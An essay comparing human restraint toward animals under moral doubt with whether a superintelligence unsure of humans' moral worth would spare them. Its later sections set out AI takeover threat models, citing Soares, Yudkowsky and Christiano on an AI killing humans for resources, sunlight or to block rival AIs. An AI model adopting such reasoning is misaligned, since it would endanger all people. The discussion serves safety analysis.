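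But Guerrero also holds people responsible for how they become sure. He argues that the more harm they might be doing, the harder they have to look into it. He describes a dogsitter who has read Descartes and believes that dogs are machines. The dogsitter keeps rolling a heavy wheelbarrow over a sleeping dog's tail because the other route is slightly longer. He could learn that he is wrong from the copies of *Scientific American* on his coffee table, but he never opens them. Guerrero blames him both for hurting the dog and for his ignorance.

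In *Abortion and Moral Risk* (2011), Dan Moller argues more mildly that the risk of doing something seriously wrong is a reason not to do it, but one that other reasons can outweigh. Its strength depends on how likely the act is to be wrong, how wrong it would be, how much the person would give up by abstaining, and how far they are responsible for facing the choice. It also depends on whether abstaining carries a moral risk of its own. In most controversies it does. Refusing euthanasia, for example, may leave a patient to suffer horribly. Meat looks like an exception, because "avoiding meat doesn't seem to be forbidden by any view".

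Not everyone accepts that exception. In 2003 the animal scientist Steven Davis argued that ploughing and harvesting kill so many field animals that a diet with some grass-fed beef would kill fewer animals than a vegan one. Gaverick Matheny replied that Davis had counted deaths per hectare, and that a hectare of crops feeds many more people than a hectare of pasture. Matheny's correction seems right, so the risks in choosing what to eat do lie mostly in eating meat.

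Moller uses the example of John Newton, the slave-ship captain who wrote "Amazing Grace", to show how a person who knows all the facts could still be badly wrong about the morality. Newton was already religious when he captained the ships, and he knew exactly how the captives were treated. He later looked back on the same facts with horror and wrote that "custom, example, and interest" had blinded him.

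### Weatherson's objection

Brian Weatherson thinks moral doubt shouldn't affect what people do. *Running Risks Morally* (Weatherson, 2014) compares two women. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and considers using an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains sweetener but might contain arsenic. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She has read the biology and the philosophy and concluded that eating steak isn't wrong, though she isn't certain. In the example, both women's beliefs are true. Weatherson says Carla would act very wrongly by using the bottle, while Martha would do nothing wrong by ordering the steak. Carla doesn't know what her act will do to people, whereas Martha knows what happens to the cow and is unsure only how much it matters.

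One of his arguments is against the rule that it is wrong to do anything that might be wrong when a safe alternative exists. Anyone who accepts this rule and has the slightest doubt about eating meat can deduce that it is definitely wrong. They could never be merely unsure, which is absurd for such a hard question. But Guerrero and Moller don't hold this rule. Guerrero's principle is about blame, and Moller only says that risk counts against an act.

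Weatherson's main argument is about motives, and it is a problem for their views too. He argues that Martha would be turning down the steak to avoid doing wrong, whatever morality turns out to require. She wouldn't be doing it for the cow's sake, because she has concluded that the cow's interests don't outweigh her dinner. Weatherson, following the philosopher Michael Smith, calls her motive "moral fetishism". A good person jumps into a river because a child is drowning, and doesn't need the further thought that rescuing children is right.

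This argument assumes that Martha either cares about the cow or doesn't. But if she is 20% inclined to think that the cow's life matters a great deal, she can turn down the steak out of hesitant concern for the cow. If Newton had given up the slave trade years earlier because of a nagging doubt, few people would call that a fetish. Weatherson admits that his view isn't particularly intuitive.

On Weatherson's view, if eating meat is wrong, people who eat it do wrong however sure they are that it's fine. The case for protecting crabs is unaffected, because a cook who is unsure whether a crab feels pain has a factual doubt, like Carla's. But if Weatherson is right, moral doubt may not protect humans from a superintelligence, because even an AI of excellent character that had concluded humans probably don't matter would have no reason to treat them well in case they do.

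### Denying minds to animals raised for meat

Most people like eating meat and dislike harming animals, a conflict psychologists call the "meat paradox". People can reduce the conflict by thinking less of the animals. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) had people eat either dried beef or dried nuts and then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave a cow lower moral status. Eating beef only indirectly affected whether they thought a cow had the mental states needed to suffer, so it lowered their concern about harming a cow more than their belief that a cow could suffer.

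*Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2011) reports three studies of Australian students' beliefs about animal minds. In the first, 63 meat-eaters rated 32 animals on ten mental capacities, including pain, fear, memory and planning. The less mind they saw in an animal, the more willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −0.42, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). People may simply prefer not to eat animals they think have minds, so this result doesn't show that anyone was rationalising.

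The second study tested whether the prospect of slaughter changes what people believe about an animal's mind. Sixty-six meat-eating students saw pictures of a cow and a sheep standing in grass. The researchers told them the first animal would move to other paddocks and graze, and the second would go to an abattoir and end up as meat in supermarkets. The students rated each animal on 15 mental capacities, using a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.30 for the grazing animal and 4.08 for the one bound for the abattoir.

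In the third study, 120 students rated a cow or a sheep and about twenty minutes later learned that they would be tasting either meat or apples. They all wrote an essay about how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket, with a plate of roast meat and a bowl of apples on the table. Then they rated the other animal, which for the meat group was the one they were about to eat. Ratings hardly changed in the apple group, from 4.40 to 4.38, but fell from 4.31 to 4.03 in the meat group. Students whose ratings fell further also reported slightly less negative feeling, as one would expect if thinking less of the animal made them more comfortable.

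The third study is the best evidence that people adjust their beliefs about animals to fit what they expect to eat, because both groups thought about where meat comes from and only one expected to eat it. But the adjustment was small. If someone's estimate of the chance that a cow matters fell in the same proportion, it would go from 10% to just over 9%, whereas in the example from the first section it had to fall below 5%. The ratings also combine pain and fear with capacities such as planning and imagining, so a lower average doesn't necessarily mean that anyone thought the cow felt less pain.

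Bastian and colleagues suggest that the effect builds up over a lifetime of meals, until people have a settled view of cows as fairly mindless and no discomfort to relieve. That could well be true, but an hour-long experiment can't test it.

### Replications

Many famous findings in psychology have disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the first two Australian studies with 959 American meat-eaters, after publishing their plan in advance. The correlation between mind and edibility was −0.45, almost the same as before. The animal bound for the abattoir again scored lower, at 4.66 against 4.81. The gap was 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 in the original. (A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary, and psychologists usually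 call 0.2 a small effect.)

But both teams always showed the grazing animal first, so some of the drop could have come from answering the same questions a second time. Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, varied the order and used a harsher reminder, a picture of a cow or pig being processed for meat. Among 311 Americans, the drop was 0.15 standard deviations. In a second study, they asked about cows or pigs in general instead of one particular animal. The slaughter picture again had a small effect (0.16), but when people saw an animal in a field and only read that it was about to die, there was no detectable drop. That version is closer to the original experiment, but it had only 115 participants, and its result didn't differ reliably from the result with the slaughter picture.

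The effect is therefore probably real, but smaller than it first appeared. Why it happens is less certain. If people deny minds to animals because they are torn between caring about them and eating them, those who care most should do it most, but Tan and colleagues found no consistent sign of that. Another possible explanation is that people do it to keep thinking of themselves as good. Affirming their own worth first should then reduce the need, but *The ‘me’ in meat* reports no evidence that this changed beliefs about animal minds.

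The third Australian study, the one with the roast meat, matters most for motivated reasoning, and Jacobs and colleagues didn't attempt it. Their work is also the only replication of the paper listed in a public database of replications, FORRT's *Don't Mind Meat?*

### Clever pigs and unread articles

People can also accept that an animal has a mind but decide that its mind doesn't matter much. Piazza and Loughnan (2016), in *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, first checked whether people think intelligence matters morally by asking participants about an imaginary alien species. According to *Homo Denialus*, an article on an animal-advocacy site, 93.5% said they would not eat the species if it was highly intelligent, compared with 60.7% if it was not.

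Participants then judged the moral standing of pigs, tapirs (pig-like animals that few Westerners have thought of eating) and an imaginary animal, all described as equally intelligent. They gave pigs the lowest standing. They seemed to give intelligence less weight when judging the only one of the three that they ate.

Although a person could reasonably think that intelligence has nothing to do with how much an animal's suffering matters, these participants had treated it as important when the animal came from another planet. They could stop applying their own standard to pigs without denying any evidence about them, and no discovery about pigs would show that to be a mistake.

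An even easier response is to avoid learning about the animals. In experiments in Britain and the United States, people who were more committed to eating meat showed less interest in articles about intelligent farm animals and closed pop-ups about those animals' minds more quickly. They treated information about pets much as other participants did. *Deliberate Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, which combines a laboratory experiment with data from university canteens, reports that people who avoid learning about intensive farming eat more meat as a result. When the researchers informed them anyway, they responded particularly strongly, but the effect was gone after two weeks.

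In the first section's calculation, an agent that can wait to find out whether a being counts morally gains by doing so. People who close the pop-up give up that gain, presumably because they suspect the answer would be inconvenient. They are more like Guerrero's dogsitter than like Douglas, who at least thought hard about pigs.

### Ethics professors at dinner

Philosophers who teach ethics can't easily avoid the arguments about meat. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust report the results of asking American professors about their moral opinions and behaviour. The respondents were 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments.

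In a survey, Schwitzgebel and Rust asked professors to rate regularly eating the meat of mammals, such as beef or pork, on a nine-point scale from very bad to very good. Among ethicists, 60% rated it on the bad side, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors outside philosophy. Later in the survey, the professors were asked whether they had eaten the meat of a mammal at their last evening meal. Among ethicists, 37% said yes, as did 38% of the professors overall.

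The ethicists did report slightly fewer such meals in a typical week, about four compared with about five among professors outside philosophy. Their answers may have reflected how they wanted to eat, which is less likely when the question is about last night's dinner. Even if the weekly figures are accurate, the difference in behaviour is much smaller than the difference in opinion. And because the questions covered only mammals, a professor who had switched from beef to chicken would count as an improvement. That switch kills many more animals, since a steer yields as much meat as more than a hundred chickens.

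Ethicists who eat beef while calling it at least mildly bad haven't rejected the argument against it by deciding that cows are mindless or don't matter morally. If they had, they wouldn't condemn eating them. Schwitzgebel's explanation is that most people aim to be about as good as the people around them rather than good by an absolute standard. An ethicist who becomes convinced that eating meat is bad but sees that colleagues still eat it may conclude that everyone is behaving slightly worse than they had thought, and keep eating it too.

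The finding doesn't hold everywhere. In 2019 Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner published a replication with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. On most issues the ethicists again behaved no better than their colleagues, but they disapproved of meat more and reported eating less of it. Both surveys rely on self-reports, so neither settles how ethicists actually eat. But the German-speaking result makes it hard to claim that moral reflection never changes anyone's diet.

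### A class on the ethics of meat

The strongest evidence that an argument can change what people eat comes from cafeteria receipts in an experiment at the University of California, Riverside. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, the philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read one philosophical article, could watch a related video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion.

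In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 in both groups contained meat. Afterwards, the share fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity.

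The two results are consistent. If the class persuaded an extra 14% of students, and all of them gave up meat on campus while nobody else changed, the share of purchases with meat would fall by about seven percentage points (0.14 × 52 = 7.3). The same drop could come from many students each eating a little less meat, so the receipts don't show which happened.

The same three researchers followed this up in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021). This time all 730 students read and discussed James Rachels's "Basic Argument for Vegetarianism", and half also watched a film with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the film made no detectable difference. Among the 113 students whose receipts the researchers could use, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23%, about as large a fall as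 in the first experiment. The share stayed constant among 226 other students who hadn't taken the class, so a change in the menu is unlikely to explain the fall.

These experiments avoid the main weakness of the surveys because they use receipts, so students couldn't misreport what they bought to look better. They are also evidence against the idea that people will always find a way to dismiss an argument against eating meat. Most of these students ate meat and could have decided that pigs are stupid or that suffering on farms doesn't matter much, but some of them bought something other than meat.

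How long the change lasts is less clear, since the receipts cover only the weeks around the class. Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante told students at another Californian college about meat's effects on the climate and on health, and found that they were still choosing less meat three years later. But the reasons they were given to cut down did not concern the animals.

Reviews disagree about how well appeals on behalf of animals work. *Interventions to reduce meat consumption by appealing to animal welfare* combines 100 studies and finds that, at least in the short term, such appeals make people about 22% more likely to eat less meat or say they would. Many of those studies measured only what people said or intended. A later review restricted to the most rigorous trials found much smaller effects. According to Faunalytics' *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn’t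 Easy*, the review's researchers consider getting people to eat substantially less meat and other animal products an unsolved problem. Attempts to reduce only red and processed meat were more than three times as effective, but people may have eaten more chicken and fish instead.

The class also didn't quite test how people act on doubt. Rachels argues that factory farming causes terrible suffering for the sake of a pleasant taste, rather than asking readers to abstain in case he is right. The students who changed what they bought may have been convinced or only worried, and we can't tell which from the questionnaire. Either way, their teacher had assigned the argument, so refusing to read it would have meant skipping coursework. Giving up the meat took little sacrifice, since the same restaurants sold meals without it, and 45% of their larger purchases still contained meat.

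## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Most people who doubt that eating meat is right go on eating it, but some cut down. Governments and industries have been about as uneven. Side by side, the main cases look like this:

| Case | Did people admit doubt? | What did restraint cost? | How much did treatment change? | Who pressed for it? | Did it last when the cost rose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
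| Chimpanzees in US laboratories | Moral doubt only | Little, since few projects still needed them | A great deal: the experiments ended | Activists, primate experts, senators | Untested |
| Rats and mice in US laboratories | Moral doubt only | A lot, since laboratories use tens of millions | Little: the main law leaves them out | Campaigners, through a lawsuit | No: Congress overrode the settlement |
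| Hens | Moral doubt only | About 0.2 euro cents an egg to end EU cages | Barren cages went, but a third of EU hens still live in cages | Campaigners and voters | Mostly, though Nevada suspended its law |
| Pigs | Moral doubt only | 87p a pig to replace carbon dioxide; about 20% on some Californian pork | More room for many sows, but birth crates and gas remain common | Campaigners, voters, government advisers | Yes, in California |
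| Fish | Yes, though less since 2003 | Little for a salmon, perhaps more than an anchoveta is worth | British farms mostly stun fish; boats rarely do | Advisers, campaigners, welfare labels | Hardly tried where it costs most |
| Crabs and lobsters in Britain | Yes, openly | Little, since big processors already stun them | Legal recognition, but no sign yet of the promised guidance on boiling | Campaigners, vets, scientists | Untested |
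| Octopuses | Yes | Nothing, since the banned farms did not exist | None for the octopuses that boats catch | Campaigners and legislators | Untested |
| Farmed insects | Scientists did | Little in 2013, when the industry was new | Almost none | A few scientists | Nothing to test |
| Endangered species in the US | Yes, about what a species is worth | Sometimes thousands of jobs | Condors and ferrets survived | Campaigners and courts | Sometimes: owls won, but the Tellico Dam went ahead |
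| Meat eaters | Many have moral doubts | A preferred meal | Seven percentage points fewer purchases with meat after a class | Philosophers and teachers | Unknown |

Doubt about sentience explains very little of the difference in how these animals are treated. Hardly anyone doubts that chimpanzees, mice and pigs feel pain, yet their treatment ranges from retirement to suffocation with gas. British law recognises crabs as sentient but not flies, although flies meet more of Birch's criteria for sentience.

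### Four explanations of restraint

In most of these cases, people gave up little by showing restraint. American states banned octopus farms that nobody had built, and the NIH gave up chimpanzees when few projects still needed them. Mice would have been expensive to protect, and Congress left them out. The northern spotted owl fits this pattern least well, because protecting it eliminated thousands of jobs. But the people who lost those jobs hadn't made the decision, so restraint may depend on how much the people who decide have to give up, which can be much less than the total loss. California's voters are a partial exception because they pay the higher pork prices themselves, although they voted before they saw those prices.

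A low cost wasn't enough by itself, either. Insect farmers could kill larvae quickly for very little money, and almost no government requires it.

People also favour animals that resemble them or that they like. Victorian legislators gave extra protection to cats, dogs and horses. *Defining a Farmed Animal* (Javanaud and Poore, 2026) reports that China leaves dogs off its official list of farmed animals, though people there still kill 10 to 20 million a year for meat. The government justified the omission by saying that traditions around eating dogs are changing. Hens fit this pattern poorly. Pigs are mammals and much more like humans than hens are, yet European farms are steadily moving hens out of cages while most sows still give birth in crates. The need to protect piglets probably explains this difference better than people's feelings about either animal.

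Substitutes helped the chimpanzees, because researchers could use cell cultures and genetically modified mice instead. They also helped the students in Riverside, who could buy meatless meals from the same restaurants. But British slaughterhouses have known for decades that argon could replace carbon dioxide, and most haven't switched, even though customers would get the same pork. A substitute seems to work best when users would have wanted it anyway, as with drug tests that predict human reactions better than animal tests do, and switching to it then hardly counts as restraint.

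Organised campaigners contributed to nearly every improvement, so they seem almost necessary for restraint, though far from sufficient. Their worst failure was over laboratory mice, where their lawsuit ended with Congress making the exclusion permanent. The European petition against cages has not yet produced a law.

Pressure from outsiders, combined with little loss to the people deciding, fits the ten cases better than likeness or substitutes do, but only loosely. Campaigners choose animals that the public likes and fights they think they can win, so the four explanations overlap. With so few cases, someone who preferred a different explanation could probably make it fit.

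### Rules about how to use animals

When treatment changed, the usual result was a rule about how people may use or kill the animal. Victorian scientists needed a licence and an anaesthetic to experiment on live animals. Californian shops may sell pork if the sow had enough space. British cooks may eventually have to kill a lobster before boiling it. Even the Endangered Species Act lets an oil company harm some whales by accident if its ships follow set conditions.

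Javanaud and Poore quote the EU's basic law on farmed animals, which aims to prevent "unnecessary pain, suffering, or injury". Officials applying the word "unnecessary" have to take farming for granted and ask only whether the farmer needs to cause the pain. The law also excludes invertebrates and laboratory animals without giving a reason. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, a psychology paper on how people judge torture and killing, observes that farms emphasise humane slaughter while treating the animal's death "as a given".

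People can hold this view sincerely. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer argues that nobody should buy the products of factory farms. *The Conscience of an Omnivore*, one of the replies, answers that a duty not to be cruel to animals doesn't imply a duty not to eat them, and that people may put human good first. It gives the example of someone killing three attacking dogs to save a child. Most people would do the same, but they would be saving a life, whereas Huemer objects to causing severe suffering for a small pleasure.

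People rarely end an established use of animals outright. The NIH's chimpanzees are the best example among the ten cases. In 2020 China banned the eating of land animals that it classes as wild, which ended the established industries of farming civets, porcupines and bamboo rats for food, as Javanaud and Poore note. But China did this to protect people, after the outbreak of COVID-19.

If a superintelligence treated humans as humans have usually treated animals, its doubts might lead it to kill them painlessly.

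### The widening circle

A hopeful reader can answer that these cases show moral progress that is still unfinished. In 1869 the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote that people's benevolence at first takes in only the family, then a class, a nation and all humanity, until "its influence is felt in the dealings of man with the animal world". He thought that moral standards differ from age to age but move in the same direction.

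Peter Singer put Lecky's passage at the front of *The Expanding Circle* (2011), which argues that altruism began as an evolved drive to protect relatives and neighbours, and that people have turned it into an ethic they choose. Singer attributes much of this change to reasoning. People who have to justify their conduct to others need reasons that don't depend on who they are, and those reasons also apply to strangers. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Peter Singer on the Expanding Circle* (2004), he says that the only "justifiable stopping place" is a circle that includes every being able to feel pleasure or pain.

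Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, goes further and argues that the trend tracks moral truth. His evidence is that people across the world have turned against slavery, torture, wars of conquest and the exclusion of women from voting. The murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. All these changes fit a single outlook that Huemer calls liberalism, in which people are moral equals, individuals have dignity, and gratuitous violence is wrong.

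Huemer then tries to rule out other explanations. Evolution is too slow to explain the decline of racism in the 1960s. Industrialization might have made slavery inefficient, but votes for women and the end of judicial torture would each need a different explanation. He finds it hard to believe that so many separate causes happened to push in the same direction. He thinks it more likely that people are gradually discovering what is right.

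The process he describes needs only a few people in each generation who are slightly less biased than the rest. They can't see far past their own culture. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. But they are more likely than average to be writers, professors or politicians, so they can shift their society's views a little, and the next reformers start from there.

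If Huemer is right, the treatment of animals may be at an early stage of moral progress. People kept slaves for thousands of years, and then every country outlawed slavery within about two centuries. A superintelligence that reasoned better than any human reformer might make the remaining progress quickly and include humans in its moral circle.

Huemer says that Britain could have kept its empire by force and let it go largely because the British had a conscience. But Indians could strike, boycott and refuse to obey, and enslaved people could run away or revolt. Animals can do very little of this, and they are not among the issues Huemer bases his argument on. A trend among people who can resist each other is weak evidence about how an agent will treat those who can't.

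### Growing numbers and shallow concern

The number of animals that people kill for food has grown throughout the period in which animals were supposedly entering the moral circle. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* describes a continuous rise over sixty years. *Animal Lives Affected by Meat Consumption Trends in the G20 Countries* estimates that about 5 billion poultry were killed for meat eaten in these countries in 1961 and about 50 billion in 2020. The number of pigs killed rose from about 187 million to 738 million. The world's human population grew by a factor of about 2.5 over the same years.

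The number of land animals slaughtered each year is still rising. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) gives a total of 87.9 billion for 2024, 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. At 1.85% a year, the number slaughtered would double in about 38 years, although Faunalytics finds that growth has tended to slow.

These figures reflect wealth as well as attitudes. People buy more meat as they get richer, so concern for animals could have grown even if rising incomes outweighed its effect. Pollo (2024), in *Animal Ethics and the Anthropocene*, sees signs of moral progress in the EU treaty's recognition of animal sentience, but accepts that the figures for factory farming could support the opposite conclusion.

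*Beyond the Expanding Circle* offers a way to reconcile the two by separating the circle's width (which beings count at all) from its depth (how much their interests count). The circle has clearly become wider, since British law now recognises crabs, but it is still shallow. Huemer calculates in Cato Unbound that if an animal's suffering mattered a thousandth as much as a human's, farming the 74 billion animals then slaughtered each year would be as bad as putting 74 million people through the same conditions. Hardly any government acts as if animal suffering mattered even that much.

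Others doubt that the circle has steadily widened. The pseudonymous writer Gwern points out in *The Narrowing Circle* that people once had serious duties to gods, graves and sacred animals, and that medieval courts put rats and insects on trial and acquitted some of them. Modern people call it progress when the circle widens, but when they exclude something, they tend to say it never counted. An atheist can fairly reply that nobody wrongs a god who doesn't exist, but snakes exist, and they lost protection where people stopped considering them sacred. The stronger party can stop protecting a weaker one because it has changed its beliefs about the facts, without becoming less kind.

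The blogger Peter McCluskey accepts that moral concern has widened somewhat, but thinks this was driven mostly by practical advantages and disadvantages and only modestly by principle. He was answering the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks more intelligent agents tend to be more ethical. McCluskey is more than 90% confident that the world will belong to agents that cooperate with each other, but much less confident that they will cooperate with humans. He says people mostly know the ethical objections to factory-farmed chicken but respond mainly to cost. It seems to him that greater wealth has made people slightly kinder to animals and that greater intelligence hasn't.

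Most of the ten cases fit McCluskey's account. The main exceptions are the spotted owl and Californian pork. Huemer's point about coincidences is also a weaker objection to this account, because one broad change could have made many kinds of cruelty less profitable at once, as people grew richer and traded with more strangers. Huemer argues against the idea that wealth and security make people liberal by pointing out that aristocrats had both and oppressed everyone else. But aristocrats lived off the people they oppressed, so treating them well would have been expensive.

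In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) argues that the historical trend Huemer describes is easier to explain if there are no moral truths for people to discover. In that case, human nature and circumstances produced the trend, and an AI with a different nature and history would have no particular reason to follow it.

Huemer is more pessimistic about individuals than about moral progress over history. In Cato Unbound he guesses that the vast majority of people avoid doing wrong only when society disapproves or the powerful forbid it. *Searching for Common Ground on Meat Eating and Public Policy* (Cato Unbound, 2020) replies that ballot initiatives on behalf of animals may show that conformity has limits, and California's voters did back Proposition 12. Huemer's two views are compatible, because a few reformers can change what everyone else conforms to. But if progress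 happens that way, it depends on a society where reformers can speak and other people's disapproval matters.

### What human behaviour leaves open

Nobody can measure how much doubt has protected animals, because that would require comparing this world with one in which everybody was sure that animals didn't matter. Animals might have fared much worse in that world, so doubt could have helped them a lot despite the poor treatment in the table.

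A few people have been that sure, or close to it, such as Descartes's followers at Port-Royal and the surgeons who thought newborn babies felt no pain. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* reports that before the 1990s American vets learned to ignore signs of pain in animals and so withheld pain relief. These cases suggest that people are more likely to give pain relief when they doubt whether a patient feels pain than when they are sure it doesn't. But Robert Hooke had no doubt that his dog suffered, and he still repeated the experiment.

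Insects can be compared, more roughly, with plants, which most people are confident feel nothing. In most countries, farmers have no more welfare rules to follow when they kill crickets than when they harvest lettuce. So far, the realistic possibility that insects are sentient has led to almost no protection for farmed insects, although scientists have taken that possibility seriously only recently and governments are slow to act.

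The ten cases in the table also overlap. The same campaign group, Compassion in World Farming, worked on hens, fish and octopuses. Birch's criteria shaped the debate about crabs and then the one about insects. If every pair of *n* cases has a correlation of *r*, together they provide about as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent cases. With ten cases and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10 / 5.5, or fewer than two. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but a much lower figure would be hard to defend for cases that share so many laws, markets and people.

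Nearly all of the cases also come from Europe and North America in the last two centuries. Other societies have differed greatly in which animals they protect. Gwern, for example, asks what would happen to India's cows if India abandoned Hinduism. Studying more of those societies would tell us more about humans, but it would still cover only one species, whose members share an evolutionary history and mostly like the taste of meat. We have no other dominant species to compare humans with.

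## What sparing humans would cost a superintelligence, and who could press it to

People have mostly held back from harming animals when they had to give up little and somebody pressed them to. Sparing humans might take a far smaller share of a superintelligence's wealth than any measure to help hens or pigs has taken of people's. But the superintelligence might face no campaigners, voters or courts.

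### Whether human bodies would be useful

Farmers keep hens and pigs for eggs and meat, and most of the harm they do comes from producing these cheaply. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, sees this as a reason for hope, because he thinks a superintelligence would have nothing to extract from human bodies and so nothing to gain from cruelty. He adds that the species now dying out are mostly ones that people find expensive to preserve, while a superintelligence would need few resources to preserve humans. He gives humanity a moderate chance of surviving with a trivial share of the universe, provided that AIs keep some human-like sensibilities from their training or that early attempts to give them good values succeed at least a little.

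Human bodies would make poor fuel. An average body holds roughly 500 million joules of chemical energy, so eight billion hold about 4 × 10¹⁸ joules. The Sun delivers that much energy to Earth in less than half a minute.

An AI could want humans for other reasons, though. The NIH bred chimpanzees because they resemble people, and an AI curious about how minds evolve might want human subjects. It might also need human workers until it had enough robots.

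Being useless to people doesn't keep an animal safe either. Egg producers kill male chicks because the birds will never lay and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) gives the example of horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors replaced them. Nate Soares says the remaining horses are there because some people enjoy having them. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless people stop its development.

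Horses became scarce largely because people stopped breeding them, but humans can reproduce without an AI's help. If a superintelligence had no use for people, they would be more like wild animals on a plot that somebody wants to build on. Their survival would depend on how much the AI wanted the land and sunlight.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

A superintelligence might eventually surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. Earth would freeze unless the AI left a gap for it. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), an essay by the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the price of that gap. At Earth's distance *d*, sunlight has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *r*, blocks a disc with an area of π*r*². Its share is therefore

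*r*² / 4*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

Yudkowsky argues against the view that an AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. This is a good argument if the AI has no interest in humans at all. But an AI that thinks humans might matter has a reason to leave them that sunlight, and because it would give up so little, even a weak reason could be enough.

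By the arithmetic in the first section, an AI that gave humans only a 1% chance of mattering should still leave the gap if destroying humans who did matter would be at least as bad as losing one part in 22 million of the Sun's output. Cutting the probability or the harm by a third would rarely change the answer. An AI looking for an excuse not to leave the gap would probably have to cut its estimates by a factor of thousands or millions.

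The AI could have to give up more than this. The gap would have to follow Earth around its orbit, and if the AI left a permanent ring open instead, it would lose *r*/*d* of the Sun's light, about one part in 23,000. The calculation also assumes that the AI already controls the whole solar system. Sparing humans would require the largest sacrifice when the AI first takes over, because nearly everything it owns would be on Earth, and leaving the planet alone would mean giving up most of the land, metal and factories within its reach.

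People already spend a much larger share of their income on nature. *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026), from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), puts spending on "nature-based solutions" at $220 billion in 2023, which includes sustainable farming and some wastewater treatment as well as protecting and restoring ecosystems. Milton (2026), in *For every dollar we spend protecting nature, we spend $30 destroying it*, reports that the $571 billion a year UNEP wants by 2030 would be 0.5% of world GDP, so $220 billion is about 0.2%. Governments' domestic spending on biodiversity and landscapes alone was $82.2 billion, or about 0.07%, which is roughly 1.6 million times the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth.

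Yet species keep dying out. UNEP cites an estimate by the conservation group WWF that monitored wildlife populations have declined by an average of 73% since 1970. One reason is that $7.3 trillion went to activities that harm nature, more than thirty times what went to protecting it. Most of that $7.3 trillion is private finance for industries such as energy and construction, so few of the people involved were trying to harm animals. But 0.07% is also only what governments choose to pay, and wild animals need much more than that. Farming alone takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land. If a superintelligence really had to give up just one part in two billion to spare humans, it could do so with far less generosity than people already show to wildlife.

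British pig slaughter is a harder case for the hopeful argument. Replacing the carbon dioxide used to stun pigs would cost 87p a pig, or about £9 million a year, and most of the industry still hasn't switched. That is roughly one part in 350,000 of national income, which the country could easily afford, but individual slaughterhouses would have to pay it while competing with others. A single AI would instead draw on one pool of resources, and leaving Earth its sunlight would take a share of that pool more than 6,000 times smaller than that.

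Some kinds of AI would not care how small a share of the Sun's light reaches Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts. At that rate, the sunlight that reaches Earth could power 1.7 quadrillion human-sized minds, more than 200,000 for each person now alive. An AI that simply added up wellbeing would compare humanity with those minds, regardless of how much of the Sun's light went elsewhere.

### A trillionth of its resources

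Soares argues in his post that an AI indifferent to humans would kill them, because it could use the energy in living things and in the Sun, and would have a reason to stop people from building a second superintelligence that might threaten it. He expects few AIs to care about people even slightly, because he thinks making an AI care a tiny bit is almost as hard as giving it the values its makers intend.

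Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied underneath. He thought an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but that Soares hadn't explained why the figure wasn't 1%. By his estimate, killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. With so little to gain, even a very faint preference for keeping humans alive, or for killing them, would decide what the AI did. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano pointed out that most societies would spend far more than that on many things, such as respecting gods "who we are pretty sure don't exist".

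Most of Christiano's estimate comes from delay. An AI that expanded as fast as possible would wreck Earth's climate and kill people as a side effect, much as farmers kill lizards when they clear a field. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by more like a month than a year. The delay matters because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. The reachable region has a radius of about 16 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year a year. Its volume therefore shrinks by about 3 parts in 16 billion a year, or one part in 5 billion. A month's delay puts about one part in 64 billion out of reach, which is within Christiano's range.

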